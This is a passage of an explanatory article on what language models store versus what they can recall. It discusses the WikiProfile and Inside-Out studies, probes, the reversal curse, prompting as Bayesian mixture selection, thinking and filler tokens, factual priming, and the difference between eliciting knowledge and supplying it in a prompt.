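The study's headline claim is that frontier models store 95–98% of the facts. That range fits Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, but GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, stored only 92%. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts stored rose from 14% at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 27 billion. The share of facts that were stored but not known also rose, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

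In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it. It helped with fewer than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage tests, which suggests that thinking mostly aids recall. Prompting the smaller Gemma3 models to reason step by step worked less well. They became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight tries, but less likely to be consistently correct.

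Part of the gap between storage and knowledge comes from the definitions. To count as stored, a fact needs to pass one of two tests, but to count as known it has to pass four out of four. Suppose all six items were equally hard and a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each. Then:

stored: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A third of the facts would seem to be stored but not known, even though the original text made no difference. The true effect must be smaller, because a model that passes one item about a fact is more likely to pass the others. GPT-5 without thinking failed the complete test for about a third of its stored facts, but it failed ordinary questions less often. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts, so it failed at least one for about 17%, roughly half the share that failed the complete test.

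The general finding does not depend on the cut-off of 0.5. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other values, and even at 0.99 the frontier models had stored nearly all the facts.

### Rare facts, reverse questions and rewording

Kandpal and colleagues found that models did badly on questions about rare facts, and the usual explanation was that the models had not stored them. WikiProfile suggests that in newer models, rare and popular facts differ more in recall than in storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

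In 10 of the 13 models, the difference between popular and rare facts was substantially larger in recall than in storage. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models, which had often failed to store the rare facts. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

Page views count readers, so they are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appeared in training. Even the rare facts were on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. A detail from a specialist manual may be much rarer, and these results do not show that models have stored it.

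Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often could not infer "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, this 9-point gap shrank to 2 points.

The models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues gave the same questions in multiple-choice form, with the correct answer among four options. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. This suggests that the reverse questions were not simply harder. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association between the two names in both directions and fail only to recall it.

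The multiple-choice result shows that the models had some usable information about the reverse questions, but it does not show that they stored the link in both directions. The options for the question about Paterson's band include "Love and Money", so a model can go forward from that band to its bassist and check whether that is Paterson, even if it stored the fact only in that direction. This explanation would also fit the experiments with invented biographies, in which recall depended on what training had associated with a name.

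A doctor who asks for the side effects of a particular drug may get a better answer than one who describes a side effect and asks which drug causes it. If the reverse question fails, supplying a list of candidate drugs may help. This example extends a result about encyclopedia facts to medicine, and WikiProfile does not test it directly.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the formal and conversational phrasings in any of 104 statistical tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered all models, both directions, open and multiple-choice questions, and runs with and without thinking. This is evidence against the idea that users need exactly the right words when they ask clear questions about facts.

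The tests have two limits. They compared overall performance, so a new phrasing could have helped the model state some facts and made it miss an equal number of others. Both phrasings also clearly asked for the same thing, whereas an expert's prompt often asks for something different from a layperson's, such as a specific measurement instead of general advice.

### Does a probe read knowledge or learn it?

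A probe is itself trained, so it could in principle supply knowledge that the model lacks. If Gekhman and colleagues had trained their probe on who makes the Volvo B58, its correct answer would not be evidence of what Gemma knows. They trained it on other questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one whose spouse they asked about in one set was the answer to a question in the other. Otherwise the probe could have learned about a marriage from a question about one partner and used it to answer a test question about the other. A probe trained on half as many questions did almost as well, which also suggests that it was not storing facts of its own.

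A probe might still learn what correct answers tend to look like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a clear case of this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which were correct. A simple classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did at least as well as the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the text itself.

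The names of companies and spouses offer fewer clues of this kind, but they may offer some. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues used to train the probe matched their dataset's wording, and the reference answers they later added by hand came from the same dataset. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer names in that style, such as "Volvo Buses" over "Volvo". Comparing the probe with a classifier that saw only the question and the answer would show how much this matters. Such a preference probably cannot explain the whole result, since many of the wrong answers are also ordinary names.

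*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. False answers that rest on a strong association pass through nearly the same internal steps as correct ones. A probe might therefore score a common misconception highly. In the Volvo example, however, the probe ranked Volvo above BMW despite the strong association between BMW and the B58.

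Villuri and colleagues also tested whether researchers need a probe or can simply ask the model. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked it whether each one followed from its premises. Half were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. In random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe gave the valid one a higher score 96% of the time.

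The model's own output contained most of this information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". This margin was higher for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins back towards zero. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was barely better than the margin, scoring the valid conclusion higher in 98.9% of pairs compared with 98.0%.

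Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This explains their own experiment well, but not the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards "correct" cannot lower K, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. P(True) also works much like the margin, and the probe still outperformed it. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and simple mazes, whereas *Inside-Out* tested facts.

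Their maze task gives some evidence that probes do not easily learn a task for themselves. A model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves, and the wrong positions gave no visible clue. On longer paths, which the small model could not follow, the probe ranked only 58% of pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that could easily learn the task from its 1,600 examples should have done better.

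*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option from a model's internal states and another to predict the option the model will choose. The internal states contain both signals, and the models sometimes choose a wrong option even when the correct one is encoded. Together with *Inside-Out*, this makes it likely that small models hold some factual knowledge that does not appear in their answers. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the probe and on which external methods the researchers compare it with.

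### What the original context gives away

The storage test in WikiProfile needs no trained probe, but the text before a fact may help a model guess it. The median text is about 100 words. In the Love and Money example, the text gives the band's home city, its founding year and three other members' names. Few models could guess "Bobby Paterson" from that, but the right year or country might be easier to infer from a similar amount of text.

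Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing. They instructed Gemini-2.5-Pro to select facts and reject any answer that was trivial or easy to guess, and the answer never appears in the preceding text. Gemma3-1B got the same texts and passed for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the items are not easy. However, a larger model is better at guessing because it has learned more about which names, places and dates go together.

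Articles about events after a model's training ended would make a good control. The model could not have stored those facts, so any correct completions would come from the context. Without such a control, 95–98% is best treated as an upper estimate of what the frontier models had stored. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because for GPT-5 it would have to account for about a third of all the facts in the benchmark.

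The test can also miss stored facts. A model that learned a fact from a news report might not continue the Wikipedia sentence in the expected way. Calderon and colleagues therefore included the version that ends with a question, because assistants often answer questions more reliably than they continue a text. For some facts, a model failed both storage tests but still answered all four questions correctly when it could think. These made up 3.2% of the facts for GPT-5-mini and about 1% or less for the other models. The model may have inferred the answers, or the storage tests may have missed the facts.

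Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the questions and marked the answers, which could favour Google's models. Calderon and colleagues had GPT-5 mark 4,160 of the answers as well, and the two graders agreed on 98.2% of them. This agreement makes biased marking much less of a concern, but the choice of facts could still favour Google's models.

The two definitions also differ on what a missing answer means. Gekhman and colleagues treat an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples as deeply hidden. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may depend on context, so the right prompt could still bring it out. One could test this by giving the three models in *Inside-Out* the text that originally surrounded each missing fact. If they then produced the answers, the cause of the failure would be the question rather than a general inability to express the knowledge. Such context would be of little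 practical use, because someone who has the original article does not need the model to recall the fact.

### From encyclopedia facts to expertise

WikiProfile tests facts that a model is likely to have stored. Its creators chose Wikipedia because developers tend to favour it as training data, and they wanted even small models to have a chance of passing the storage tests. A 95% result on these facts is therefore no reason to think that a model has stored 95% of cardiology or tax law.

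Both studies also use questions with one short answer. An expert often has to combine many facts, decide which ones matter, and notice when a standard rule does not apply. For example, WikiProfile could show that a model has stored the normal range for a blood test, but not whether the model would mention the test when asked about a particular patient. *Structured but Silent* (2026) similarly points out that most research on the gap between internal states and output concerns single properties, such as factual correctness.

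Gekhman and colleagues' definition could extend to some kinds of judgement. For example, teachers could rank pairs of lesson plans, and researchers could check whether a probe agrees with the teachers more often than the model's output does. The result would depend on how much the teachers agree with one another, which is rarely a problem for factual questions such as which company manufactured a bus. Villuri and colleagues' logic task comes closer to a skill than either set of facts. In that task, a model answered no better than chance, but a small change to the prompt could bring out information it had. But judging whether a conclusion follows is much simpler than teaching a class or diagnosing a patient.

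The results are also limited to the models tested. *Inside-Out* covers none with more than 9 billion parameters, because generating and scoring so many answers takes a lot of compute. WikiProfile includes no Claude models, and the newest models it covers are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 series. Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and the older results show no clear trend from which to predict theirs. From Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro, the share of facts that the model knew without thinking rose from 66.6% to 72.4%, but from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 it fell from 61.8% to 57.0%.

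## How context and thinking change what a model recalls

A model predicts each token from all the text before it, so its answer depends on the question's wording, the prompt's layout and the kind of document the prompt resembles. If a base model is given a question about ibuprofen written like a forum post, it is more likely to produce a forum-style reply, including the mistakes forum users make. If the same question follows two paragraphs of a pharmacology textbook, a textbook-style answer is more likely. The weights stay the same, but the context changes which stored patterns determine the answer.

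### A mixture of casual and specialist text

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a base model has learned about a medical question from two kinds of text. Casual text gives the right answer 30% of the time and specialist text 90%. The prompt leaves some doubt about which kind of text comes next, so the model's prediction is a mixture of the two. If the prompt makes casual text 80% likely, the chance of a right answer is:

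0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, or 42%

If a different prompt makes specialist text 80% likely, it is:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, or 78%

The odds of specialist text have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. By Bayes' rule, new wording has this effect if it is 16 times as likely in specialist text as in casual text. If each technical term is twice as likely in specialist text and the terms occur independently, four of them are enough, since 2⁴ = 16. In practice they cluster, so the fourth adds less evidence than the first.

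The effect can be larger for a user who sees only the most probable answer. Suppose all the errors in casual text repeat one misconception. With the first prompt, the misconception has a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, compared with 42% for the right answer, so the user sees the misconception. With the second prompt, the right answer is by far the most probable. No prompt of this kind can raise accuracy above 90%, because that is the highest accuracy the model has learned from either kind of text.

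### Prompts that locate a task

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell made an early version of this argument about GPT-3, then a base model. They wrote that its predictions cover "the ways any person could continue that prompt", rather than the ways one particular person would. They advised users to write prompts that rule out unwanted continuations.

Their main example is translation. After the words "Translate French to English" and a French sentence, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence, as if continuing the passage. Labelling the two lines "French:" and "English:" made it much clearer that a translation should follow. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. In the larger of the two models they tested, a prompt in OpenAI's original style scored 18.7 without example translations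 and 27.9 with ten. The simple labels scored 33.3 without examples.

Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples in a prompt mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned. Ten sentences are too few to teach French, so most of the ability must come from training. Adding one example to the prompt with simple labels even lowered the score from 33.3 to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. But Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat OpenAI's test with 64 examples, which had scored 38.3, higher than any of their own results. Their evidence also comes from a single translation dataset.

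Another prompt appealed to expertise by announcing a "masterful French translator". It scored 32.9 in the larger model, slightly below the simple labels, and 26.5 in the smaller one, where the labels scored 23.5. The two prompts also had different layouts, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the word "masterful".

Another of their prompts is a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. When the question was how to make sure that advanced AI is aligned with human aims, GPT-3 filled in the name Elon Musk. A famous name is plausible in such a story, whoever the real experts are. Asking for an expert makes text about experts more probable, but not necessarily expert answers.

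### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the mixture idea a mathematical form. They assume that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text unfolds. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is then an average over all possible concepts:

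p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the prediction under one concept, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. With only two concepts, casual and specialist text, the integral becomes the two-term sum above.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is unusual text because ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model still finds the right concept if the evidence inside the examples outweighs the unusual jumps between them. The weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one then shrinks roughly as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples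 and r is negative.

Xie and colleagues then tested the idea on artificial text with five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text became more accurate as the prompt contained more and longer examples. Examples didn't help when the training data had only one concept, or when they came from concepts absent from the training data. If large models work the same way, context can select expertise a model has learned but cannot supply expertise it lacks. The models in this experiment were tiny, though, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining parts of familiar ones.

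*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian account of how models use examples, and describes several later ones. Real models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models violated the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin flips and predicts heads with a probability of 60%. It draws a flip from its own prediction, adds the result to the series and predicts again. Averaged over many draws, the new prediction should still be 60%, because a made-up flip adds no information about the coin. Language models' predictions drift away from this average. The mixture is therefore best treated as an approximation that can predict the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

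Models may also learn which kinds of text are accurate. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors with shared features into personas, and that these groups help them separate true statements from false ones. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain before its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

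They then put different web domains in front of test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a 1.6-billion-parameter model got 54.7% right with no domain. It got 53.6% after boards.4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% after factmonster.com, a trivia site. A web address contains no answers, so the 7.3-point difference between the two sites must come from what the model had learned about such sources or about the words in their names.

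Gao and colleagues put an invented web domain suited to each of ten tests in front of the questions. This raised an ordinary model's average score only from 55.7% to 55.8%, while a model trained with domains improved from 56.7% to 57.2%. The prompts also contained five solved examples, which may already have shown both models what kind of text to write. In another test, starting with en.wikipedia.org made the ordinary model's output less toxic. The experiment shows that a cue about the source can change factual accuracy, but the effect depends on whether training has linked the cue to the text.

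Most prompts have no label identifying their source, so a model has to infer the kind of document from the words. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examines this with artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the source when the label was missing, which hurt them on short prompts. When a prompt had enough information to make the source easy to infer, these models did better than models trained without labels. This suggests one reason a detailed prompt might help even when its details add no facts.

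### The simulator view and the default assistant

The simulator view of language models, which AI alignment researchers have discussed since 2022, extends the idea from single answers to whole characters. On this view, a base model is a set of learned rules for how text continues, and those rules produce the characters who speak in the text, such as a doctor or a crank. Predicting a crank well means reproducing the crank's errors, so better prediction does not make every character better informed.

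The view describes how the text develops as the software samples it. Its name can mislead, because the view does not require a model to run a simulation of the world inside its layers. Predicting the training text can also require more ability than writing it did. Someone who writes down a large number followed by its two prime factors may have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that predicts the factors from the number has to factor it, which is much harder.

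Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply a version of this view to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite, among other evidence, a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. The training had made a 19th-century speaker more probable, and a 19th-century fact with it, but the model presumably still stored the current number.

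If post-training has already moved the mixture towards reliable text, prompting improves accuracy less. Suppose the assistant's default in the invented example is 15% casual text and 85% specialist text. Its accuracy is then 81% without a special prompt. A prompt that multiplies the odds of specialist text by 16, as before, raises its share to about 99% and accuracy to about 89%. The gain is 8 percentage points instead of 36.

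Post-training does not necessarily move the mixture in this direction for every subject. Raters may prefer a simple explanation to a specialist's, and a model trained on their preferences may then answer specialists too simply by default. The evidence from Marks and colleagues mostly concerns personality and misbehaviour, so it does not show how close the Assistant comes to an expert in cardiology or tax law. Anthropic also notes that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like the characters they learned in pretraining. The mixture would then describe newer models less well.

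Post-training may also hide abilities. Two anecdotes suggest that base models can recognise an author from a draft. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried the base model of GPT-4 as a writing assistant, and the character it produced repeatedly insisted that Drexler had written the text. A fairly well-known programmer gave a base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it generated a link to the repository of her drafts. The link included her name.

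A base model could plausibly learn to recognise a text's author, because knowing who wrote a text helps to predict the rest of it. A chat model might have the same information but avoid guessing names, since developers discourage bold claims that could be false. The anecdotes are weak evidence for this. Both are second-hand, and both authors had published enough to appear in the training data. Nobody counted the drafts that a base model failed to recognise, or gave the same drafts to a chat model. In Drexler's case, the subject alone may have been enough to identify him.

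### The same models with thinking on and off

Thinking gives a model context that it has written itself. As early as 2021, Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that asking GPT-3 for an immediate verdict leaves it without the scratch paper a person would use. They suggested prompts that make the model consider each option first, and warned that if it gives its verdict too early, it will only rationalise that choice in the text that follows.

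Thinking helps a model with a maths problem by letting it work through the steps. It is less clear why thinking should help with a question such as who someone married, which has no steps. WikiProfile showed that thinking recovers many stored facts, but not how. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause using three models whose thinking can be turned on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. This setting doesn't change the weights, so each model has the same stored knowledge in both modes.

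They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a collection of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The second set covered the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*, such as spouses and record labels. The models had no access to web search. Each answered every question 100 times in each mode, and the researchers calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is:

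pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 100 sampled answers is correct, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is 10% and pass@100 is 100%.

If thinking only makes fairly likely answers more likely, a model without it should catch up in pass@k as k, the number of attempts, grows. If thinking produces answers that almost never come up otherwise, the gap should remain. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and that the gap persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

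They conclude that thinking reaches answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable, although, as in *Inside-Out*, an answer missing from the samples may be rare rather than unreachable. A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. If a question asks for a year, a model that tries many different years will eventually hit the right one without having stored it. This is much less of a problem for EntityQuestions, whose answers are hard to guess, and thinking also improved accuracy on a single attempt.

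To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the results for all values of k into one number:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) ÷ pass@k without, divided by Σ k

Both sums run from k = 1 to 100, so improvements at large k count most. Less accurate models had higher Ω. The researchers infer that weaker models have more knowledge they cannot readily recall. But Ω measures relative improvement, so the same gain in percentage points produces a higher Ω when the starting score is low.

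Thinking did not seem to help by breaking questions into parts. According to the labels in SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of its 1,000 questions need only one step. The questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not benefit more from thinking than the single-step ones, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

### Filler text as extra computation

The researchers tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is that extra tokens help whatever they contain, because the model does more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

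This is possible because filler tokens give the model more vectors to compute with, and attention can bring the results to the point where the answer begins. When the model writes out its own thinking, a result from the last layer can also become a word that passes through all the layers again. Filler doesn't allow this because the researchers choose every word in advance.

Switching thinking on could also help by itself, for example if post-training had included more examples in that mode. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues kept thinking switched on but used the sentence "Let me think." only once. The long filler did consistently better than the single sentence, so length had an effect of its own. But on SimpleQA-Verified, results improved only until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, and they declined steadily from 4,096 to 16,384.

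One of their questions was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered correctly after long filler, but not after the single sentence. The two years are so close that chance could explain any one of these answers, so the averages are much better evidence than this example.

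The benefit of filler may be specific to recent models. Early studies of step-by-step prompting found that filler did nothing, and later ones showed that developers could train models to use it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models trained to think have picked up this ability without developers intending it.

Filler accounts for a large part of the improvement on a single attempt. With its own thinking, the model answered 27.9% of SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% of EntityQuestions correctly, excluding 25 and 39 questions respectively. Even if the model had answered all the excluded questions correctly with thinking, filler would still reproduce about 60% of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA-Verified and 75% on EntityQuestions. Some of that comes from switching thinking mode on rather than from the length of the filler. Across the full pass@k curves, no amount of filler matched real thinking,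 so the content of the thinking must matter too.

### Related facts as cues

The other explanation is that the model recalls related facts while it thinks, and these make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after a theory in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve.

To test this, the researchers used a second model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to extract the facts from each stretch of thinking. They then removed facts that only repeated the question, and any statement that gave away either the correct answer or the answer the model had actually given. Finally, they switched thinking off and asked the question again with the remaining facts in the prompt. For comparison, they used a prompt of about the same length that only repeated a sentence saying it contained no factual information.

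The facts worked much better than the filler, and a short list of them recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. The list did even better when thinking mode was on and the list replaced the model's own thinking. In that setup, it matched full thinking on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens.

For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra. The model also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given that list with the statement that Birendra was the tenth king removed. When it was given filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

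The priming in this example can be understood as an ordinary effect of context. The first nine kings are the natural context for the tenth, just as the start of a Wikipedia article is the natural context for a fact further on. The model has written some of the context that a user would otherwise have to provide. In terms of the mixture, a list of accurate facts may also make accurate text more probable, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the help that particular facts give.

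The fact lists might still have narrowed the choice to a few names, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The results were worse than with the full list but still considerably better than with filler. Related facts clearly help, though some of the benefit seems to come from seeing the answer in the list.

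These results all concern questions with one short answer. An analyst might get a better judgement from a model by having it describe similar cases first. Factual priming gives some reason to try this, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test this kind of task.

### When the recalled facts are false

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash use web search to check every fact extracted from the model's thinking. They called a stretch of thinking "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false. They left out stretches that contained no facts or that they could not classify from the search results.

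| Questions | Right answers after clean thinking | Right answers after thinking with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could produce both invented facts and wrong answers, which would create such a gap even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore also compared clean and hallucinated thinking within each question, using only questions with at least ten samples of each. They plotted the two success rates against each other and fitted a line, expecting a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. They conclude that false facts lower accuracy even within the same question.

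The effect is probably real, but the slopes do not measure its size well. Success rates based on as few as ten samples have large chance errors, and errors in the variable on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. The checking model was also instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may have counted as false. And a false fact might be a sign that recall had already gone wrong in that sample, not the cause of the wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise accurate thinking would test causation better.

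Gekhman and colleagues also simulated how much selecting among samples would improve accuracy, using 100 samples per question and a web search for every fact. Keeping only samples whose thinking mentioned facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only samples in which those facts were all correct would raise it to 31.3% and 59.8%, a gain of about three percentage points on each benchmark. A user who can search the web would do better to look up the answer, so the result is mainly of interest to developers, who could reward accurate intermediate facts during training.

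## Drawing knowledge out versus putting it in

The list of Nepal's kings counts as elicitation because the researchers had removed the statement that the tenth was Birendra. If they had left it in, a correct answer would only have shown that the model could find the name in the prompt. Supplying knowledge in the prompt this way is instruction. Many prompts both elicit and instruct, so a useful definition has to include a way to tell how much of an answer came from the prompt.

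One way is to give the same prompt to a control, meaning a person or model that reads and reasons equally well but doesn't know the subject. If the control improves, the prompt must have supplied something. Only the rest of the model's improvement counts as elicitation:

elicited gain = model's gain from the prompt − control's gain from the prompt

Suppose a prompt raises a model's score from 40 to 80 and the control's from 5 to 15. The model gained 40 points and the control gained 10, so the prompt elicited about 30. The control has to be able to follow the prompt, because a control that cannot read would gain nothing from a textbook, and the formula would then count everything the model learned from the textbook as elicitation.

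How likely the model already was to give the answer also matters. If a model gives an answer with probability p, singling that answer out takes −log₂ p bits of information. A one-in-eight answer takes 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million answer takes about 20. Since a model gives almost any text some tiny probability, whether an answer was "already there" is a matter of degree.

### From a cue word to a web search

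Suppose someone asks a model about a headache that became unbearable within seconds. Doctors call this a thunderclap headache and treat it as an emergency, because it can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

Adding the cue word "neurology" to the question is almost pure elicitation. The word picks out one field of medicine, which takes 6 bits if there are 64 fields to choose from, and a control who knows no medicine would learn nothing about headaches from it.

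The term "thunderclap headache" doesn't mention bleeding either, so a model that brings up bleeding has supplied that fact itself. But the user has already recognised which details matter and which category they fit. If she had written "migraine", she would have given the model a false premise. A correct technical term can therefore contain a judgement that a layperson would have needed the model to make.

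Worked examples are harder to classify because they can do either. Three case notes, each with a diagnosis, might only show the model what kind of answer the user wants. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A single example can show which kind of answer the user wants without teaching any arithmetic. But if one of the notes describes a thunderclap headache, the model can copy its diagnosis.

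A long specification might contain the rule "send anyone whose headache peaked within a minute for an emergency scan". This rule is an instruction that a careful reader with no medical training could apply. The model still has to match the patient's own words to the rule and handle cases the specification doesn't cover. Its answers to those cases are the best place to look for elicited knowledge.

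Pasting a clinical guideline into the prompt gives the model the medical facts, so it only has to read them. The multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile are a milder case, because the model has to supply only the 2 bits needed to pick one of four options.

When a model searches the web, the knowledge comes from the pages it finds, not from the user or the weights. That knowledge is not latent expertise. The model still has to think of the right search terms and recognise relevant pages, and a prompt can elicit those abilities.

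### Whose expertise is in a borrowed prompt?

Dan Shapiro, co-founder of the laser cutter company Glowforge, considers its job descriptions a secret weapon for attracting staff. He turned his method for writing them into the many-page prompt that Mollick borrowed. In his One Useful Thing essay, Mollick describes adding an ordinary job description for a technical director to the end of the prompt. Claude made the description much more evocative while keeping the necessary details. Mollick, who says he is no expert in job descriptions, described this as shared expertise.

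*Job Description as a Love Letter* (2024) presents Shapiro's method as a guide for people. It advises hiring managers to start with why the company will fail without the person they hire. They should call a qualification a requirement only if the company would reject an excellent candidate, referred by a friend, who lacked it. Shapiro also replaces stock phrases. Instead of "excellent management skills", he describes someone whose staff "would follow you anywhere", because a mediocre manager would readily claim the first but might hesitate to claim the second.

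If the prompt contains rules like these, the output reflects the expertise of three parties. Mollick knew what the job involved. Shapiro knew what attracts good candidates and, from experience, which requirements to drop. Claude could write warm, fluent prose and apply general advice to a job that Shapiro had never described. Only Claude's part can be latent expertise, and the fluent prose hardly counts, since Claude writes that way by default.

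Shapiro's guide also mentions a case that is close to a control. A pastor in rural Missouri wrote to apologise for plagiarising Glowforge's job listings, which he was using as a pattern for his church's own. He worked only from the finished listings, without a prompt or a model. Evidently any competent writer can learn much of the method from examples, which suggests that the prompt mostly puts knowledge in rather than drawing it out.

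An experiment could test this by having one model write job descriptions from three prompts: a plain request, the single line "write this as a sincere letter to your dream candidate", and the full prompt of many pages. Hiring managers would rate the descriptions without knowing which prompt produced each one. If the single line did nearly as well as the full prompt, the model must already have known most of the method. Mollick compared only the descriptions before and after, so we can't tell from his example how many of the pages mattered.

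The answer might also differ for later models. Shapiro's guide has been on the web since June 2024, so they may have trained on it. If a model has, the guide's title alone could cue rules that a prompt had to spell out for an earlier model.

### The enzyme system and the Erdős problems

Two disputes about AI discoveries turn on the same question of where an answer came from.

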